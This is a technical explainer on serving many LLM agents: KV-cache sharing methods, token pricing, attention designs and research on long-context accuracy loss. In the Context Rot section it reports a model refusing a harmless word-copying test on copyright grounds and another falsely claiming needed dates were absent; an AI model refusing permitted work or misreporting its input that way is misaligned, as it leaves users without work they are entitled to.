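Storing differences reduced caches by a factor of 11.2 on Qwen2.5-7B and 17.5 on Qwen2.5-14B, so ten agents need the space of about 1.8 full caches on the 7B model and 1.5 on the 14B model. The factor of 17.5 is hard to reconcile with the other measurements. On the 14B model, an average of 59.6 blocks differed out of a typical 500 to 700, which would suggest a factor of about 8 to 12. Bian and colleagues attribute the better compression to the larger model's bigger cache per token, but a bigger cache per token enlarges the stored differences and the full cache in the same proportion.

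At a factor of 11.2, the 100 agents of the running example would need about 97 GB instead of 983 GB. This is an extrapolation, because the main test used at most ten agents. That test replayed recorded runs of two social simulations, GenerativeAgents and AgentSociety, on one A100 GPU, and measured how many agents the server could handle while finishing each round within 1.5 seconds. TokenDance reportedly supported up to 2.7 times as many agents as vLLM with prefix caching, but individual results vary widely. At 16 requests per second on the 7B model, TokenDance supported eight agents and vLLM two, which exceeds the reported maximum ratio. For AgentSociety at four requests per second, TokenDance supported four and vLLM three.

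With three agents, the joint pass was up to 1.17 times as fast as analysing each request separately. The maximum speedup rose to 2.57 times with ten agents, then fell to 1.73 times with twenty. Scheduling took up part of the gain in the larger groups.

TokenDance also inherits CacheBlend's approximation. With random sampling turned off, its outputs matched those of ordinary serving for the whole run in three of eight scenarios. In the other five, small numerical differences eventually changed an agent's response, which carried over into later rounds. Bian and colleagues measured when the outputs diverged, but not whether they got worse.

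### Estimating the correction instead of recomputing it

KVCOMM takes another approach to the dependence of keys and values on earlier text. It stores examples, called anchors, that record how the keys and values of the same text changed when different agents' prompts came before it. For a new message, it finds similar anchors and uses them to estimate the correction. It then rotates the keys to the right positions, adds the correction to the keys and values, and starts generating without a normal prefill. If it finds no similar anchor, it does the full prefill and stores the result as a new anchor.

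KVCOMM cut the time before the first output token by a factor of up to 7.8, from about 430 to 55 milliseconds. The test used five fully connected agents running Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 GPU, each receiving 1,000 input tokens and writing 512. Across the workloads, KVCOMM could reuse more than 70% of the caches. In a four-agent test on 1,319 school mathematics problems, it reused 95%, and accuracy fell by less than 2.5%. The paper's summary describes this as no loss of quality, but a loss of one or two points could cancel the gain from another debate round.

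KVCOMM shortens prefill, but it reduces the terabyte of cache copies less than TokenDance does, because each agent still gets its own adjusted cache and the anchors take up additional memory. KVCOMM also requires all agents to use the same model with rotary position embeddings, so a group that mixes models cannot share caches this way.

Agents that run on the same base model may have different adapters, which are small sets of additional weights for specialized tasks. These agents cannot share an ordinary prefix cache, because different adapters produce different keys and values from the same text. With 16 such agents and a shared context of 32,000 tokens on Llama3-8B, separate caches take 64 GB. *ForkKV* reduces this to about 5 GB by storing one common part and a small remainder for each agent, with a 1.6% loss of accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark. Sharing everything and ignoring the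 remainders lowered accuracy by 21%.

### Putting the shared text first

A simpler remedy is to reorder the prompt. If every prompt begins with the same question and messages and ends with the private text, ordinary prefix caching can reuse all the shared text. The result is exact because each shared token follows the same text in every prompt.

In *MORTIS*, Ma, Dantanarayana and colleagues (2026) automatically reorder prompts in programs where several model calls use the same data. In the programs they tested, 51% to 92% of shared tokens missed the prefix cache because different text came before them. For example, a fact-checking program sent the same claim at every step but put different instructions before it each time. MORTIS analyses the program's code, moves stable and widely shared text forward, and puts each step's instructions at the end. It also predicts which caches the program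 will need again.

Jobs finished 1.08 to 1.99 times as fast as with SGLang, and 1.45 times as fast on average. The tests ran Qwen3-32B on one GPU with four programs, for fact-checking, coding, tool use and financial analysis. When memory was plentiful, nearly all of the gain came from the new order.

Reordering the prompt keeps the cache exact but can change the model's answers. Accuracy rose from 16.3% to 21.9% on fact-checking, from 14.1% to 18.7% on tool use and from 34.9% to 37.2% on financial analysis, and fell from 55.3% to 54.8% on coding. These results show no clear sign of harm, but the programs tested were workflows with only a few steps. Debating agents may respond differently when their role instructions come after 50,000 tokens of messages.

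In a debate, the amount of prefill depends on whether each agent's list of messages includes its own answer. The usual protocol shows each agent only the answers of the others. Agent 1's list then starts with message 2, while agent 2's list skips from message 1 to message 3, so every pair of prompts differs from some point onward. With 100 agents and an unlimited cache, the server would still process about 5,000 of the 9,900 messages that agents read in a round. If every agent instead reads the same complete list, the server processes only 100. Adding one message to each prompt therefore cuts the remaining prefill by about 98%.

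Full-transcript visibility suits this arrangement well, because each round only adds text to the end of the shared part. The server can keep everything from earlier rounds and process only the new messages and the private text.

### Keeping caches until agents need them

Reuse also requires that the cache still exists when the next request arrives. When memory runs out, servers usually delete the least recently used cached text. This rule first deletes the cache of an agent that has waited a long time, even though that agent may be about to run.

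*Learning Agent Execution for KV-Cache Management in Agentic Serving* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of prompt tokens vLLM could take from the cache was about 44 percentage points lower under this rule than with unlimited memory. Their system, CacheScout, learns which agent usually runs next and keeps or reloads that agent's cache. It reduced the average time to the first output token by up to 78%, but raised the number of requests handled per unit of time by at most 15%.

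*KVFlow* (Pan, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses a known order of agents in the same way and reports speedups of up to 1.83 times for one workflow and up to 2.19 times for many at once. It always deletes the changing part of a prompt first and protects the fixed instructions. In an all-to-all group such as a debate, the changing part contains the other agents' messages, which the agents have in common, so a policy that works well for a chain of specialists can be a poor choice.

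### From tokens to prices

Users of commercial models pay by the token and do not see how much computation or memory their requests use. Most providers charge much less for cached input, so the same number of tokens can cost very different amounts.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists prices per million tokens of $8 for input, $0.20 for input read from the cache and $40 for output. For the same three categories, Google Cloud charges $3, $0.15 and $15 for Gemini 4 Neon, while OpenAI charges $2, $0.20 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol and $10, $1 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. Cached input costs a tenth as much as new input with both OpenAI models, a twentieth with Gemini 4 Neon and a fortieth with Claude Fable 5.2. An older Anthropic price list set cached input at a tenth of the price of new input, so Anthropic's discount has become much larger.

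The table applies these prices to the running example of 100 agents and four rounds, where the question and each message are 500 tokens long. According to the growth formulas, the agents read 15.05 million tokens with last-round visibility and 30.2 million with the full transcript. They write 200,000 tokens in both cases.

| Model | Last round, no caching | Last round, cached | Full transcript, no caching | Full transcript, cached |
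|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $161 | $27 | $312 | $42 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $128 | $13 | $250 | $16 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $48 | $6 | $94 | $8 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $32 | $5 | $62 | $8 |

The cached figures are a best case, in which all prompts contain the same messages, including the agent's own, in the same order, and the provider processes each message only once after round 1. They include a 25% surcharge for storing text in the cache, which OpenAI charges for GPT-6 Astra and Google will introduce for Gemini 4 Neon on January 12, 2027. If a program sends all 100 requests at once, the cache may not be ready for most of them. It would work better to send one request first and the others once the provider has processed the shared text.

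Caching cuts reading from 97% of the cost of the full-transcript debate on Claude Fable 5.2 to about half. Hidden reasoning, which providers bill as output, can then easily cost more than the reading. If each agent reasoned for 2,000 tokens before every message, this would add $32, about four times the cost of all the reading.

Reading also still grows with the square of the number of agents after a discount, so a price 40 times lower pays for about 6.3 times as many agents, and one 10 times lower for about 3.2 times as many. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's input and cache prices for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens, which reduces this advantage further. With 500-token messages and last-round visibility, prompts exceed that length at 545 agents.

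Prices are a poor measure of computation. Google Cloud listed Gemini 4 Carbon at a promotional price of $2 per million input tokens through November 30, 2026, and $4 from the next day. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per input token than its predecessor. A flat price per token also doesn't reflect the extra attention work a token needs in a long context. Because prices change, a study that compares agent groups only by their bills may rank them differently a few months later. Token counts, with cached and uncached input listed separately, remain comparable.

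### Whether newer attention designs remove the problem

All the calculations for Qwen2.5-14B assume full attention, in which every layer keeps keys and values for the whole context. Many newer models use less memory. How far they solve the problem depends on whether they shrink the cache by a constant factor or change how it grows as the context gets longer.

| Design | Cache of one agent | Attention work for one context |
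|---|---|---|
| Fewer key-value heads | Smaller, grows with the context | Quadratic |
| Compressed keys and values, or fewer bits per number | Smaller, grows with the context | Quadratic |
| Sparse attention (each token uses a limited selection of earlier ones) | Grows with the context if all tokens remain available | Close to linear, apart from the work of selecting |
| Fixed window of recent tokens | Stops growing once the window is full | Linear |
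| Linear attention and other recurrent layers | Fixed size | Linear |
| Hybrid of recurrent and full-attention layers | Grows in the full-attention layers only | Quadratic in those layers only |

Bian and colleagues mention methods that store cached numbers in two or three bits instead of 16. With two bits, the cache of Qwen2.5-14B would shrink from 192 to 24 KiB per token. But if each agent keeps its own cache, total memory grows with the square of the number of agents, *n*², so this eightfold reduction makes room for only 2.8 times as many agents.

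The same applies to hybrid models, which Zhang and colleagues describe as common among recent models. If three quarters of the 48 layers in Qwen2.5-14B were recurrent, a 50,000-token context would take 2.5 GB plus a fixed amount for the recurrent layers. The 100 separate copies would still take about 246 GB, and doubling the number of agents would still roughly quadruple the memory needed.

In a model with only recurrent layers, memory and computation grow more slowly. Each layer processes the text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary, called its state. The group's memory then grows only with *n*, and unshared prefill with *n*² instead of *n*³. The linear part of the computation remains because every agent still has to process *n* messages. For the group of 100, attention makes up about half of the prefill, so removing it entirely would only halve the work. With 1,000 agents, removing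 it would save about 90%.

Recurrent layers also make reuse harder. A server can reuse the cache of a full-attention layer up to any point where two prompts agree, but it can reuse a recurrent state only at the few positions where it has saved a checkpoint. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, vLLM sometimes deleted a checkpoint but kept the attention cache that depended on it. As a result, requests could not use up to 38% of the attention cache they found. On one set of software-engineering tasks, vLLM had to recompute 46.2% of all prompt tokens. Keeping checkpoints together with their caches, and only for agents that were still running, lowered that share to 29.1%.

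The methods in TokenDance and KVCOMM do not work on these layers because a recurrent state mixes all earlier text, so a server cannot extract one message's part and move it to another position. Putting the shared text first still works if the server saves a checkpoint where that text ends.

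## How much models lose as their input grows

Long-context degradation is the fall in a model's accuracy as its input grows, even when the input still fits in the context window. It is also called context rot, as in *Context Rot* (2025), a study by Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software.

When a long input degrades a model's performance, the model answers as usual, with no error message, but more of its answers are wrong. Overflow occurs when the input is longer than the window, so the server rejects it or a program cuts part of it off. It is easy to detect because a program can count tokens in advance. In the running example of 100 agents with 500-token messages, each agent reads 50,000 tokens under last-round visibility, about 5% of a million-token window. This input is far too short to overflow the window, but the agents may still make poor use of it.

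Accuracy can also fall because the task itself gets harder. Finding the cheapest of 1,000 offers takes more work than finding the cheapest of ten, for people as well as models. A clean test of degradation therefore keeps the task fixed and adds only text irrelevant to the answer, though few tests do this completely.

### Effective context length

A model's effective context length is the longest input at which it still meets an accuracy threshold. Researchers set this threshold either at a fixed score or at a fraction of the model's own score on short inputs.

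When agents read each other, a model's effective length can limit the number of agents much more than its context window does. In the earlier example with 500-token messages, GPT-6 Astra's input limit allowed 1,844 agents if each read only the last round, or 614 in round 4 if each read the full transcript. If the model's effective length for the task were 64,000 tokens, these limits would fall to 128 and 42.

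A model's effective context length depends on the task and the performance threshold. The same model may find a name in a million tokens but fail to add up figures scattered over 50,000 tokens.

### Three early tests

The simplest long-context test is the needle in a haystack. Researchers plant one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask the model a question about that sentence. Models soon scored close to perfect, so researchers made harder tests.

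*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the answer's position in the input affects accuracy. Models received a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and the researchers varied where that document appeared. With 20 documents, GPT-3.5 answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right document came first, but only 53.8% when it came tenth. This effect has since weakened, at least for simple retrieval. Chroma placed needles at 11 positions in tests of newer models and found no notable difference. In Chroma's copying task, however, models handled an unusual word best when it came near the beginning.

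*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made effective length a standard measure. It has 13 artificial tasks, such as finding several needles, following a chain of variables and listing the most frequent words. A length is effective if the model scores at least 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, on inputs of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4 had a window of 128,000 tokens but an effective length of only 64,000. Leading models now have windows about eight times as long, and the best retrieval scores remain high over most of that range.

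In most needle tests, the question shares words with the needle, so a model can find the answer by matching them. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) uses questions that share almost no words with the needle. For example, the model must identify which character has been to Helsinki from a sentence stating that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so it has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short inputs to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens.

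GPT-4o is several generations old. NoLiMa also tests outside knowledge along with retrieval. Chroma notes that 72.4% of its question-needle pairs require facts from outside the text, such as where a museum is. Newer models may do much better, but the long-context scores OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra don't show this, because they come from a test in which the request and the text share words.

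### Context Rot

Chroma's study is the best known attempt to isolate the effect of input length. It covered 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and models from the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. Chroma has a commercial interest in the result because it sells retrieval software, which selects short passages so that a model can read less. But it published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

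In its main experiments, Chroma extended the needle test by keeping each question and needle fixed and varying the amount of surrounding text across eight input lengths. The text came from either essays by the investor Paul Graham or research papers. For each of these two topics, Chroma wrote one question and eight needles that answered it, some close to the question in wording and meaning and others more distant. The better models did well on short inputs even with the distant needles, so those needles were not too hard to match to the question. As the input grew, accuracy fell, and faster with the distant needles.

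Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that do not answer the question. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate. The needle gave the classmate's advice to write every week, while a distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. One distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Claude models often declined to answer when they were unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

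A more realistic experiment asked models 306 questions about long chat histories, giving them either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. Letting them reason before answering helped with both versions but did not eliminate the gap. The gap was largest for Claude models, mainly because they often declined to answer. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not include the dates it needed, although they were there.

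In the last experiment, models had to copy a sequence of 25 to 10,000 words that were all the same except one, for example "apple" repeated many times with a single "apples". This required no search, yet every model's accuracy fell as the sequence grew. Some models kept writing the repeated word until they reached their output limit. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced unrelated text, and Claude Opus 4 sometimes refused, once on the grounds that copying might infringe copyright. Because the output grows along with the input, the experiment does not show whether the models had trouble reading a long text or writing one.

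Chroma's results are strong evidence that the models of mid-2025 used long inputs less reliably than short ones. They are less useful for deciding how much text an agent should read, because Chroma set no accuracy threshold and so gives no effective length for any model. Most of the models also have successors more than a year newer.

### Why one planted sentence is an easy test

Suppose 100 agents have reviewed the design of a bridge, each in a 500-token message, and another agent reads all 100 messages. It might have to answer either of these questions:

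- What is the access code for the site office?
- How many of the reviewers consider the design safe?

Only one message mentions an access code, so the agent has to find one sentence and can ignore the other 49,900 or so tokens. For the second question, it has to judge every message. One reviewer may write "safe", another "no objections", and a third "acceptable if the bolts are replaced". The agent must interpret each reply and keep an accurate count.

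If the agent handles each message correctly 99% of the time, it answers the first question correctly equally often. Its chance of judging all 100 messages correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%. This assumes that errors are independent and ignores cases in which two errors cancel out. To get all 100 right 90% of the time, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable on each message.

With 200 reviewers, the chance falls to 13%, even if the agent is equally reliable on each message. Scores on a test that requires combining many facts can therefore fall steeply partly because of the number of facts rather than the length of the text. For an agent in a large group, the two usually grow together. The agent may need to count votes, notice that two messages contradict each other, or find the step where several arguments diverge. A high score on a needle test is weak evidence that it can do any of these.

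*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of aggregation by having models classify many separate pieces of text and then answer questions about the totals. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now more than a year old, each scored below 50%.

### Scores of recent models

Developers now mostly report two harder tests. One, multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR), gives the model a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about the same animal. The model then has to reproduce one particular response, such as the third poem. The eight-needle version has eight such requests. The score measures how closely the model's text matches the right response, so it is not the percentage of correct answers.

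GraphWalks contains a long list of links between nodes named with meaningless codes. In the breadth-first search (BFS) version, the model starts from one node and follows links outward step by step. In the parents version, it has to find every node that links directly to a given one. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it found.

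The MRCR scores for GPT models come from OpenAI, and the MRCR score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Aigazine, a news site. The GraphWalks scores for Claude models come from Agentpedia, a site for developers, which took them from Anthropic's documentation. The GraphWalks score for GPT-5.5 comes from Digital Applied (2026).

| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256K–512K) | 96.3% (512K–1M) |
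| MRCR, eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) |
| MRCR | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 78.3% (1M) |
| GraphWalks, BFS | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, BFS | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, BFS | GPT-5.5 | – | 45.4 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Mythos 5 | – | 97.5 (1M) |
| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 83.3 (1M) |

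Retrieval has improved quickly. On the longest inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol fell 26.2 points short of a perfect score, while GPT-6 Astra fell 3.7 points short. Claude models before Opus 4.6 scored around 18.5% on MRCR, according to Aigazine. The software developer Simon Willison said OpenAI "may have vanquished" one of the ongoing challenges of long contexts.

That seems right for retrieval, including retrieval among near-identical items. But progress has not been steady: All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* describes a decline in multi-needle retrieval from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, even as software engineering improved. OpenAI's figures are also the highest scores each model achieved across reasoning effort levels. Someone who runs hundreds of agents may choose a cheaper setting, which could perform worse.

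The GraphWalks results are less favourable. At a million tokens, Claude Mythos 5, the version of Claude Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, scored 97.5 on the parents task and 79.4 on BFS. Both tasks use the same kind of input at the same length. In the parents task, the model looks for one code throughout the list, while in BFS each step depends on the results of the one before, so an early mistake affects every later step. With a threshold of 90, the effective length of Mythos 5 would be at least a million tokens on the parents task, but between 256,000 and a million on BFS.

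Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks input means a larger graph, which makes the search harder, so the decline on BFS does not come from length alone. Comparing the two tasks at the same length is therefore more informative than comparing results at 256,000 and a million tokens.

These models are slightly older than the current leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Few scores by input length are available for those newer models. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with other models leaves the long-context results for Claude and Gemini blank.

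Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports only one long-context test for Claude Fable 5.1, ProgramBench. Agents receive a finished program and its documentation and must write code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, slightly more than Claude Fable 5 (86.3%) and Claude Opus 5 (85.4%). Some of its runs filled the whole million-token window, so the model can do useful work over long stretches. But Anthropic does not break the score down by length, so the result doesn't show whether performance fell as the context grew.

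Anthropic also describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. That exceeds its context window, so such a task must span several contexts. Performance on such a task shows how well the model works with notes and other aids, which is a different ability from using a million tokens at once.

### Agents whose surroundings grow

In most of these tests, the model receives the whole text at the start. Agents usually have to find information themselves, and their context grows as they work. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measures how well they do this. It adapts 15 office and data tasks that agents carry out with tools such as email, calendars, spreadsheets and databases. In one task, the agent collects final exam dates from a university's course website and from emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet.

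A program can add courses, announcements and irrelevant emails, without changing the instructions, until the material an agent would need to read reaches a chosen length, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model made 75 attempts at every length, and an attempt counted as a success only if the final result was entirely correct.

The table gives accuracy in percent at four of the seven lengths. The last two columns use the full results and apply thresholds of 85% and 50% of each model's own score at 8,000 tokens.

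| Model | Window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K | Effective length (85%) | Effective length (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 | 32K | 64K |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 | 16K | 128K |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16K | 96K |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 | 16K | 64K |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200K | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.0 | 5.3 | 16K | 32K |
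| GLM-4.7 | 200K | 76.0 | 42.7 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 16K | 32K |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 8K | 32K |

All seven models lost most of their accuracy, and their effective lengths were far below their context windows. The ranking depends on the threshold. Claude Opus 4.5's effective length is twice GPT-5.2's under the stricter threshold but half of GPT-5.2's under the looser one. One more success in 75 attempts at 32,000 tokens would have doubled GPT-5.2's effective length under the stricter threshold, so an effective length is better read as a rough range than as an exact limit.

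Some of this loss occurs because runs exceed the model's context window. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, but its runs averaged 433,000 tokens when the environment held 128,000. The program dropped the oldest text when the window was full, and the agent had to call tools again to recover it. DeepSeek-V3.2, which has the smallest window, had the same problem.

Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at the same length was only a third of what it had been at 8,000 tokens. Overflow can hardly explain this drop, because its runs averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its window. But the surroundings contained 128,000 tokens, so on average the agent cannot have read everything it needed. Zeng and colleagues found that most models stopped making more tool calls once the surroundings reached about 96,000 tokens, even with more left to read. In one run, an agent searching a shop for certain products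 looked at the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the shop had more than 200.

Agents in a debate cannot fail in quite this way, because a program puts the other agents' messages into their context. Other failures in LOCA-bench happened after the agent had read the text, and these could also happen in a debate. One agent retrieved a machine's vibration reading of 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. Another was told to keep an existing file's column names but wrote its results under different ones. Zeng and colleagues rarely saw such errors when the context was short.

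LOCA-bench isolates length less well than Chroma's needle tests do. More courses can mean more exams to enter, and because scoring is all-or-nothing, one wrong entry fails the whole task. The decline therefore reflects both longer contexts and more chances for error, as in the bridge reviewers example. The models tested also date from late 2025 or earlier. Retrieval has improved since then, so current models would probably score higher.

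Part of the loss came from how much text entered the context. When GPT-5.2 could write code that called the tools and returned only the final result, its accuracy at 128,000 tokens rose from 38.7% to 49.3%. This recovered about a third of the accuracy it had lost between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

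## Whether length or competing content causes the loss

Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls in long inputs. One explanation is that length itself does the harm, with every added token reducing accuracy somewhat even if it carries no information. The other is competing content, which is text that resembles or contradicts the needed information. Long inputs usually contain more of it, so most long-context tests cannot separate the two causes.

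If length causes the loss, neutral padding should lower accuracy, and replacing the padding with similar, competing text of the same length should make little further difference. If competing content causes it, neutral padding should do almost no harm, while a few similar statements should lower accuracy even in a short input. For a group of agents, the answer determines whether they need to read less text of any kind or only fewer messages that compete with each other.

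### How tokens compete for attention

When a model writes a token, each attention head gives every token in the context a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the needed token has the score *s* and the other tokens have scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the weight of the needed token is:

exp(*s*) / [exp(*s*) + exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …]

Suppose the needed token has a score of 10, so its exponential is about 22,026. A thousand dissimilar tokens with a score of 0 add 1 each, or 1,000 in total, which leaves the needed token with 96% of the weight. Three near-copies with a score of 9.5 instead add about 13,360 each, or 40,080 in total, which leaves it with 35%. It would take about 40,000 dissimilar tokens to reduce its weight that much.

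The formula therefore allows for both explanations, and which one matters more depends on the gap between the scores. If the dissimilar tokens scored 7 points below the needed one instead of 10, about 2,000 of them would take as much weight as the three near-copies.

If the gap between the relevant token's attention score and the other tokens' scores stays fixed, length alone eventually causes the loss. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that the relevant token's weight then approaches zero as the number of tokens *N* grows. For the token to keep its weight, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of *N*. Going from a thousand tokens to a million, for example, requires a gap 6.9 points larger.

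*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that fits the competition explanation better. Its *N* counts only effective distractors, whose scores have a real chance of coming close to the needed text's score. If these scores vary randomly around a common average, the highest one tends to rise as distractors accumulate, so the needed text's advantage must grow at least with the square root of log *N*. This is a minimum because the proof considers only the strongest distractor, not the combined weight of all of them.

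Neither result shows that real models fail for this reason. A model has many heads and layers, and training may produce gaps large enough for any practical length. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023), an early analysis of diluted attention, also points out that dilution need not change a layer's output.

### The case for length

A model can fail on a long input because it doesn't find the text it needs, or finds it but reasons badly with it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and essays by Paul Graham in between. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU), programming (HumanEval) and adding up three of 50 listed variables.

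A separate run tested whether the model could recite the evidence and the question word for word. With inputs padded to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, about as many as without padding, but its accuracy on the questions was 24.2% lower. On the variable task, its task score fell by 59 points within the first 7,000 tokens, while its recitation score fell by only 8.

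Essays might still distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, Llama and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 on the variable task. Putting all the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence sat next to the question, reduced the losses, but Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

Finally, they masked the padding so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. The position numbers still counted the masked tokens, so the evidence and the question remained just as far apart. The table gives accuracy without padding, in percent, and the change in percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens.

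| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Change | Mistral-7B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

If hidden tokens cannot distract a model, these losses seem to leave only length as the cause.

The evidence is weaker for larger models. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, 3 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and none on the variable task. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The results for Claude are hard to use because two of its four rows are identical, probably through a copying error. Du and colleagues did not test recitation on these models, which sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so only two small open models support the finding of a loss despite perfect retrieval.

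Even for those two, reciting the evidence on request does not show that a model attends to it while solving the problem. To solve the problem, the model must find the right facts at each step without being asked for them.

Du and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence, then solves the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recited evidence and the question. On GSM8K problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on two question-answering tasks from the RULER benchmark.

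The remedy works on simple problems, but it does not show whether length or distracting text causes the loss, because the new prompt is shorter and also free of distracting text. Some of Mistral's gain may have another cause, since its accuracy rose from 70.6% to 76.2% even without padding.

### The case for competing content

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) kept the input length and the evidence's position fixed and changed only the surrounding text. The evidence was a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. The neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. The competing filler was sentences in the same form as the evidence, with the subject drawn at random from 51 nouns.

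On Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy stayed between 0.96 and 1.00 with neutral filler at up to 32,000 tokens, but was 0.11 to 0.21 with competing filler at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Three of the other four models, which had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, also lost almost no accuracy with neutral filler at up to 4,000 tokens. The exception was OLMo-2-1B, whose accuracy fell to 0.91 at about 2,000 tokens.

Most of the accuracy loss came from direct contradictions. Because the program drew subjects at random, some competing sentences gave a different code for the same river. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 0.97 to 1.00 without such a contradiction and 0.25 to 0.52 with at least one. Competing sentences with the same form as the evidence but a different subject made very little difference.

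Contradictions in the inputs weaken the headline comparison considerably. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another as 7310, even a perfect reader could only guess which is right. Every input of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction, and those of 32,768 tokens contained about 50 on average.

Liu measures loss in nats, the natural logarithm of how many times less likely the correct answer becomes. A model that found every code for the river and considered them equally likely would lose about 3.9 nats at 32,768 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 4.76, so the question's ambiguity could account for more than 80% of its loss. At 2,048 tokens, a single contradiction made it lose 1.37 nats, about twice the 0.69 it would lose by considering two codes equally likely. Competing content therefore seems to do some harm beyond making the question ambiguous, but much less than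 the fall in accuracy suggests.

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short input. Across 126,473 trials with 512 to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of this attention explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model. The logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%.

The comparison favours attention partly because length varied only fourfold, which limited how much it could explain. In inputs without contradictions, attention explained only 2% to 10%. The result also shows only that attention predicts accuracy, not that it affects it, because Liu did not change the attention to see whether accuracy changed. A model that fails to recognize the evidence for some other reason might also attend to it less.

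### The dispute over masking

Liu objects that a masked input is not equivalent to one full of irrelevant text. A model normally sees thousands of tokens between evidence at position 100 and a question at position 30,000. Masking leaves a huge gap there, unlike anything the model encountered in training, and this may itself cause errors.

Liu used the same neutral filler twice, once visible and once masked. On Qwen2.5-1.5B with 32,000 tokens, accuracy was 0.96 to 0.99 with visible filler and 0.48 to 0.54 with masked filler. The evidence was equally far from the question in both cases, so distance alone cannot explain the loss from masking, at least in this simple task.

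An odd result from Du and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Llama lost 19.4 points on HumanEval with 30,000 visible whitespace tokens and 50 points with the same number of masked tokens. If masking only removed distraction, it should have reduced the loss.

Whitespace has a similar problem. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of visible neutral text, 53.9% with that text masked, and 36.0% with the same length of whitespace. Whitespace lowered the score by 23 points, compared with fewer than 2 for visible neutral text. Most of the harm from whitespace must then come from something other than the number of tokens, possibly the fact that long runs of blanks are also unusual in training data.

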